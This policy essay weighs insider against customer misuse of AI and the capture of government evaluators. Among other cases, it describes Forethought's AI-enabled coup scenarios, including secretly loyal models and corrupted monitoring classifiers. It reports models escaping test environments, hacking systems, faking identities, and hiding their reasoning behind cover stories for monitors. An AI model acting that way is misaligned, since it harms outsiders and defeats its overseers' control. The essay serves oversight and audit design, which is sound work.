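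None of this proves that anyone in the White House has changed a finding. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. But the centre no longer publishes its reports, so the public would be unlikely to notice if the White House did suppress a finding.

Capture could benefit a company as well as the president. Critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please an industry that the administration has asked to police itself. A company might also use its connections against a competitor. On June 12, Anthropic halted access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department order that covered all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff (Fortune, 2026). The order reportedly came after Amazon gave the administration a report on a way around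 Mythos 5's safeguards (RANE, 2026).

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also develops competing models. It may simply have found a serious flaw and told the right people, and nothing public shows that it meant to harm Anthropic. But a private report seems to have helped take two leading products off the market for more than two weeks. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

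### Ways to limit the overseers

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under procurement and export laws that Congress had not written to oversee AI companies, so Anthropic would have been just as vulnerable to these actions if nobody had proposed an AI regulator. This weakens the case for doing without one, but it also means that a new regulator should have tighter limits on its powers than those laws contain. In June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the legal process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

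Having several overseers is a good safeguard against capture. If state offices, a federal centre and private evaluators all examine the same companies, a company or a president has to capture more than one of them to hide a problem. Whether this also protects companies from punishment depends on who can give orders.

Suppose there are three overseers who act independently. In a given year, each has a 10% chance of trying to shut down a company for a bad reason and an 80% chance of spotting a real danger. These numbers are invented.

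| Who can order a halt | Chance of an abusive halt | Chance of stopping a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 10% | 80% |
| Any one of three | 27% | 99% |
| Any two of three together | 3% | 90% |

Requiring two of three overseers to agree works better than having a single overseer on both counts. The advantage shrinks if the same president appoints all three, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes. A sensible design might let each overseer publish a warning alone but require two to stop a model. However, having several overseers increases the worry about privileged access, because more officials would handle the strongest models.

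Courts are the most direct protection against punishment by the government, and they helped Anthropic. In court, the government's lawyers retreated from Hegseth's claim that military contractors could do no business with the company. They said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But the case also shows how slow and deferential courts can be, and a smaller company might have given in. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk while it considered the case, citing in part the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation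 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judges can do less about the other two worries. A company won't sue a regulator for being too lenient, and people can't challenge a use of a model if they don't know about it. Legislatures can investigate both, although CAISSI still wasn't publishing its reports when the Associated Press wrote about it, about three months after Congress began asking why. Legislatures can also write narrower laws. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress had different threats in mind when it passed the Act that the D.C. Circuit applied. The Pentagon would have had a much harder case to make if Congress had used the phrase "an adversary" in that Act too.

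Publishing test findings helps most against capture, because other experts can then challenge a test that looks too generous or notice when an expected report never appears. It also makes punishment harder to disguise. If CAISI had published tests of Claude before February, the Pentagon would have had to explain any security claim that contradicted them. The government has been moving away from publication. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released a voluntary testing framework it finished in August. Publication does little about privileged access, and evaluators will always have to withhold some details that would help attackers.

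**Secure tenure.** Evaluators with fixed terms, a guaranteed budget and protection from dismissal without good cause could publish an unwelcome finding and keep their jobs. This would have been useful at CAISSI. Tenure protects evaluators from the president better than from the industry, since someone hoping for a job at OpenAI can be lenient without any threat of dismissal. A waiting period before such jobs would help, but it would make recruiting even harder. Tenure wouldn't have prevented the punishment of Anthropic, because Hegseth didn't need an evaluator's agreement. It also wouldn't limit officials' privileged access, and it would make an official who abuses that access harder to remove.

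**Limits on the state's own use.** The law could require evaluators to test models on the company's computers, forbid them to copy the weights or pass their access to other agencies, and have a separate body review the logs. These rules would address the worry about privileged access more directly than the other proposals. They wouldn't prevent capture, and an official who wants to punish a company could still do so without using its models. They also wouldn't cover models that agencies buy or receive through partnerships, as agencies did with Mythos.

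Congress could close part of that gap by banning the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and setting its own rules for autonomous weapons. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, no matter which company supplied the model, and elected representatives would have made the decision. Someone with access to classified records, which Anthropic never had, would still have to check that the Pentagon complied.

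## Whether customers or insiders could do more harm

Whether developer oversight should take priority over user oversight depends largely on who could do more harm with AI, the millions of people who use it or the few who control it. Companies have recorded a great deal of misuse by customers, most of it fairly small in scale. Concern about insiders is based mainly on hypothetical scenarios, but in some of them one person ends up ruling a country.

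### The case for putting users first

A popular AI service has hundreds of millions of users, and the company running it doesn't know who most of them are. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use AI to do serious harm. A service with 500 million users would have 5,000 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would most likely have none.

Companies also keep catching customers who misuse their models. The cases include romance scams, fake lawyers and covert propaganda. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in half a year, though many of the account holders may have done nothing dangerous. Anyone with a limited budget for oversight has good reason to start with harm that is already happening.

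Staff are easier to hold responsible than customers. Their employer knows their names, can check their backgrounds and can log their work. Police can much more easily arrest an engineer in San Francisco than a scammer in Cambodia. Most employees also work alongside colleagues who might notice and report something odd.

Customers could also cause a catastrophe. AI companies run filters against biological weapons because a single customer with enough help might kill a very large number of people. The case for prioritizing oversight of users therefore doesn't require treating fraud as more important than mass death.

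Its weakness is that it compares the number of people without considering how much damage each could do. Five thousand malicious customers are a greater danger than one malicious executive if each can do about the same damage, but an executive may have a stronger model, fewer safeguards and far more computing power.

### Regulating those who operate AI

The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, made a related argument in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was studying how to hold AI companies accountable. The center argued that regulators should focus on operators, "the parties responsible for deploying algorithms", because operators decide how an algorithm affects society. If an algorithm caused harm, regulators would ask whether its operator had been malicious or negligent, and set the penalty accordingly.

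In this sense, a bank that uses a model to assess loans is an operator, but an ordinary user isn't, and neither is the person applying for the loan. An AI company that uses its own model internally is also an operator, so the argument gives regulators a reason to examine internal deployment. It is a better argument against regulating how companies train their models than against regulating how they use them.

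The think tank's example of job applications shows a problem with looking only at operators. More than 700 companies relied on one vendor's tools to screen candidates. The think tank used this to warn that companies can't always prevent harm by themselves. But if the vendor introduced a fault, it could affect applicants at all of these companies, and a regulator could find it faster by examining the vendor than by examining each employer.

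NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) recorded the argument in a footnote but did not adopt it. The agency wanted both developers and deployers to be accountable, because developers know most about how a model works and deployers choose where to use it. NTIA accepted that end users can also cause harm, but considered developers and deployers the most relevant targets for policy. Communications Daily (2024) quoted NTIA's head as saying that the consequences of AI "can't just be the end user's responsibility".

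### AI-enabled coups

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the worst that insiders might do. They ask how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state. They worry most about AI company leaders, heads of state and military officials.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but they are rare in mature democracies. Someone who wants to seize power there needs soldiers and officials to help, and most would refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways.

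One is an AI workforce that is loyal to a single leader. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that obeys any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers argue successfully that these would reduce productivity. In another, an army buys robots that obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority if they conflict. The leaders needn't be planning a coup when they ask for obedient AI, because obedient staff are also useful for ordinary work.

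AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve their owner while working for someone else. In its April 2025 report, Forethought believed that hiding a loyalty in a well-known model would be very difficult at the time, because it would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would notice. An executive whose AI systems did the engineering would avoid both obstacles. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties may improve, but outside auditors could have weaker AI than the company they were examining and might not have access to its training data.

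Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. Forethought estimates that by 2030, AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A leader with that workforce would need very few human accomplices, so it would be much less reassuring that there are few insiders. Executives could ask for unmonitored access, saying it would make them more productive or reduce legal risk, and their employees would find it hard to refuse.

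All three depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to take power. Forethought considered this far beyond the systems of early 2025. The two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies have handed much of their work to AI. The report explains how a coup could happen, but that isn't evidence that someone will attempt one.

### A secret loyalty, step by step

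One route to a coup that Forethought describes starts inside an AI company and ends in the army. The table adds what a company would see if it monitored only its customers.

| What happens | What monitoring customers would show | What might reveal the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents that obey the chief executive replace most of the engineers | Nothing, because no customer is involved | Employees who object before they leave |
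| The chief executive tells the agents to make the next model secretly loyal | Nothing | Logs that the chief executive can't switch off |
| The new model passes its safety tests and helps to train its successors | Customers getting normal answers | An outside audit of the training data and code |
| The army buys systems built with a later model | A government customer keeping to its contract | The army's own tests, or a comparison with another supplier's systems |
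| The chief executive orders those systems to seize power | A customer that has broken no rules | Nothing in time |

The army in this story is both a customer and the victim. A company looking for misuse would be watching the wrong party, and the person giving the orders would decide whether to close the army's account. The loyalty might even spread to the monitoring, because Anthropic's misuse classifiers are versions of Claude. If someone had corrupted every new Claude model, they would have corrupted the classifiers too.

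The plan could also fail at any stage. An engineer might talk to a journalist, later training might erase the loyalty, or the army might buy from several companies. If each of the five steps had an even chance of working, the plan would succeed about 3% of the time. That figure could be too low, because an executive with very capable AI would have its help at every step. There are also other routes to a coup, such as hacking military systems that someone else built.

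User oversight could help against some of those routes. If a president wanted military AI that answered only to the president, a company could forbid this in its contract and refuse to build it. Forethought recommends such contract terms, partly because a government can't change them by itself. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how hard it is for a company to insist on its terms, and Anthropic couldn't see whether the Pentagon was following them.

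To guard against executives, Forethought proposes outside audits for secret loyalties, security that works even against senior staff, and logs of internal AI use that reviewers can read alongside each person's role. One objection is that a powerful executive could abolish these safeguards. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist some of these changes. It also expects that many potential plotters would try to take power only if they happened to get an easy chance.

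### Danger before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* criticised safety policies centred on testing a model just before its release. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but they give much less protection against someone stealing an unreleased model, an employee misusing it, or the model pursuing unintended goals during training.

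METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them. It also pointed out that training a model is harder to reverse than releasing one. A company can withdraw a model from sale or tell its staff to stop using it, but thieves can still steal it as long as the company keeps a copy.

METR wanted companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before employees used it widely, and to monitor how employees used it. It still thought tests before release were necessary. In its article, METR based its argument on how models work and did not present any cases of harm.

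In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and researchers later found that the agents had built their own message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during its own cyber tests. In some of these, the models created fake identities online or tried to insert malicious code into a public software project.

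These incidents confirm that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it. No employee is known to have ordered a break-in, so they aren't evidence of insider misuse. But an employee who wanted to break into another company's systems would now have a tool that has already done this without being told to.

### Stronger unreleased models

The danger from insiders also depends on how much better their models are than those available to everyone else. In August 2026 the difference at Anthropic seemed modest. The company described its unreleased Model 2 as a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used Model 2 heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. But Model 2 was a smaller advance than the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos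 earlier in the year.

By late November the gap between released and unreleased models had apparently grown. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

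Mills's sources were anonymous, and her article contains no test scores that would let outsiders measure the gap. Some public evidence comes from an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that its internal models are much stronger. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

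The companies were nevertheless debating whether to keep future frontier models to themselves. This would stop customers from misusing those models directly, but it would also give insiders the exclusive access that worries Forethought. User oversight would look more successful because the most dangerous models would have no customers, but the danger from insiders would grow.

Forethought would prefer companies to share powerful capabilities with the public. If that is too dangerous, it wants many people inside the company to have access, along with auditors and officials from both the executive and the legislature. This would prevent one person from having a monopoly, but every additional person with access could misuse the model or lose control of it. Whether to restrict access or widen it therefore depends on whether customers or the company's own leaders pose the greater risk, which remains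 uncertain.

### Changes to Grok

In 2025, people at xAI repeatedly changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, in ways that affected what it told the public about politics. Grok answers questions in public on X, the social network that Elon Musk also owns.

In February, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who made the change without asking anyone (Fortune, 2025). He said the company reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025).

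The next change came at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, posted a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Musk had been promoting similar claims, which have no good evidence.

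Late the following day, xAI said that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" and bypassed its review process. The Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) that the company promised to publish Grok's prompts and prevent employees from changing them without review.

This explanation is plausible, but it came from xAI's investigation of itself. Both changes suited Musk, since one protected him from criticism and the other repeated his opinions. An employee trying to please him might have acted alone, but outsiders could not have distinguished that from a quiet instruction by someone senior.

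In July xAI openly changed the prompt, after Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the July 4 weekend, the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company apologised and blamed an update with outdated code, which it said had made Grok too easily influenced by extremist posts on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

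The promise to publish prompts may not have worked fully either. Willison noticed that the history of xAI's published prompts lacked one of the instructions the company blamed for the July episode. He later added that something he had criticised in the same post might be an interface bug. He thought xAI should publish new prompts automatically, because publishing them by hand was clearly inadequate.

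The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* describes how the newspaper tested the effect of xAI's prompts. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts that xAI had used over time. By July 11, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on subjects like abortion. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

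This is good evidence that xAI's instructions changed what Grok said, but it doesn't show whether the answers changed anyone's mind. Political bias isn't always misuse. A newspaper owner can choose an editorial line, and xAI published at least some of its July instructions. But the company was advertising Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking".

Monitoring customers would not have caught any of this, because someone who asks about baseball has done nothing wrong. The review process xAI promised in May could stop a rogue employee but would not stop a change the owner wanted.

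Outsiders noticed the February change because users could read the prompt, and the May change because the new instruction affected questions that had nothing to do with South Africa. Golbeck suspected that the instruction triggered the answer far more often than its writer intended. If the instruction had affected only questions about South African politics, it might have lasted much longer.

### Frequent harm and severe harm

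One way to compare the two dangers is to multiply how often each kind of misuse happens by how much damage it does. As an invented example, suppose customers misuse AI 100,000 times a year and cause $10,000 of damage each time, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that the worst kind of insider misuse would cause $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of that happening is one in 1,000 per year, the expected damage is also $1 billion a year. It rises to $10 billion if the chance is one in 100 and falls to $100 million if the chance is one in 10,000.

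We can't determine from past experience which of these probabilities is right. If five companies each operated for four years, a total of 20 company-years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no coup attempts even if the true risk were 14% per company per year. A record with no attempts therefore can't rule out a risk of one in 100, let alone distinguish it from one in 10,000. Older models also lacked the abilities that a coup would need, so even a much longer record would be weak evidence about future models.

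The comparison becomes even harder if it includes a catastrophe caused by a customer, such as a biological attack, because it then depends on two small, unknown probabilities. Companies have tested whether their models help with biological weapons and have built defences against this, but their safety frameworks usually leave out deliberate misuse by their own leaders.

The two kinds of harm also differ in whether people can improve oversight afterwards. A company that discovers a romance scam can improve its filters before the next one. Forethought fears that the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely, so people might never get the chance to introduce better oversight. This is a reason to take some precautions before there is a clear case of insider misuse.

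The possibility of a catastrophe doesn't justify every precaution, because people can imagine an unlimited number of them. Measures that take little effort and would also catch smaller abuses are the easiest to defend. For example, logs of how executives use internal models could reveal a secret election campaign as well as preparations for a coup. A ban on all internal use until auditors had examined every model would need much better evidence, because it would stop a great deal of useful work.

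### What the lack of insider cases means

Companies publish figures on banned customers, but there is no comparable public record of misuse by their own staff. The scarcity of known cases could mean that insiders behave well, or that nobody outside can see what they do.

How much to infer from an absence of reported misuse depends on how likely misuse is to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI executive has seriously misused an internal model. If the public would hear about such misuse 90% of the time, hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the public would hear about it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 19%. Outsiders have little reason to think the chance of hearing about it is close to 90%, because internal use produces no customer complaints and companies control the logs.

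An independent reviewer could learn more by reading a random sample of internal logs, taken from a copy that executives can't edit and including the logs of the most senior people. Finding no misuse would be informative only if the reviewer was good at spotting it. To test the reviewer, a company's board could secretly authorise a few trusted employees to make suspicious requests, such as asking an unreleased model to plan a covert election campaign.

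If the reviewer found no real requests, that would be fairly strong evidence that insiders weren't making them if the reviewer had caught 18 of 20 planted ones, but very weak evidence if the reviewer had caught only two. Some of the planted requests would also need to come from senior accounts, because a security team may be slower to report those. METR has already tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring by attacking it, but it has focused mainly on what AI agents might do without permission.

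It would also help to know how each case came to light. If companies usually found and disclosed insider misuse themselves, a lack of disclosures would be more reassuring. If cases mostly emerged years later through lawsuits or former employees, others would probably remain undiscovered. Users discovered the February change to Grok, and in May the public saw the strange answers before xAI explained them. Those two cases suggest a problem with visibility, but both involve one company, and Grok's answers were unusually public.

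Conversation logs might not reveal a secret loyalty that someone had trained into a model. Researchers could test whether auditors can find such loyalties by planting some in copies of a model and counting how many the auditors found. They could run the test with and without giving auditors the training data and code, as Forethought recommends, to learn how much that access helps. If auditors found nearly all the planted loyalties and none in the models that companies use, that would be good evidence that those models had no secret loyalties. The auditors would have to repeat the exercise for each new generation, since a more capable model might be better at hiding a loyalty.
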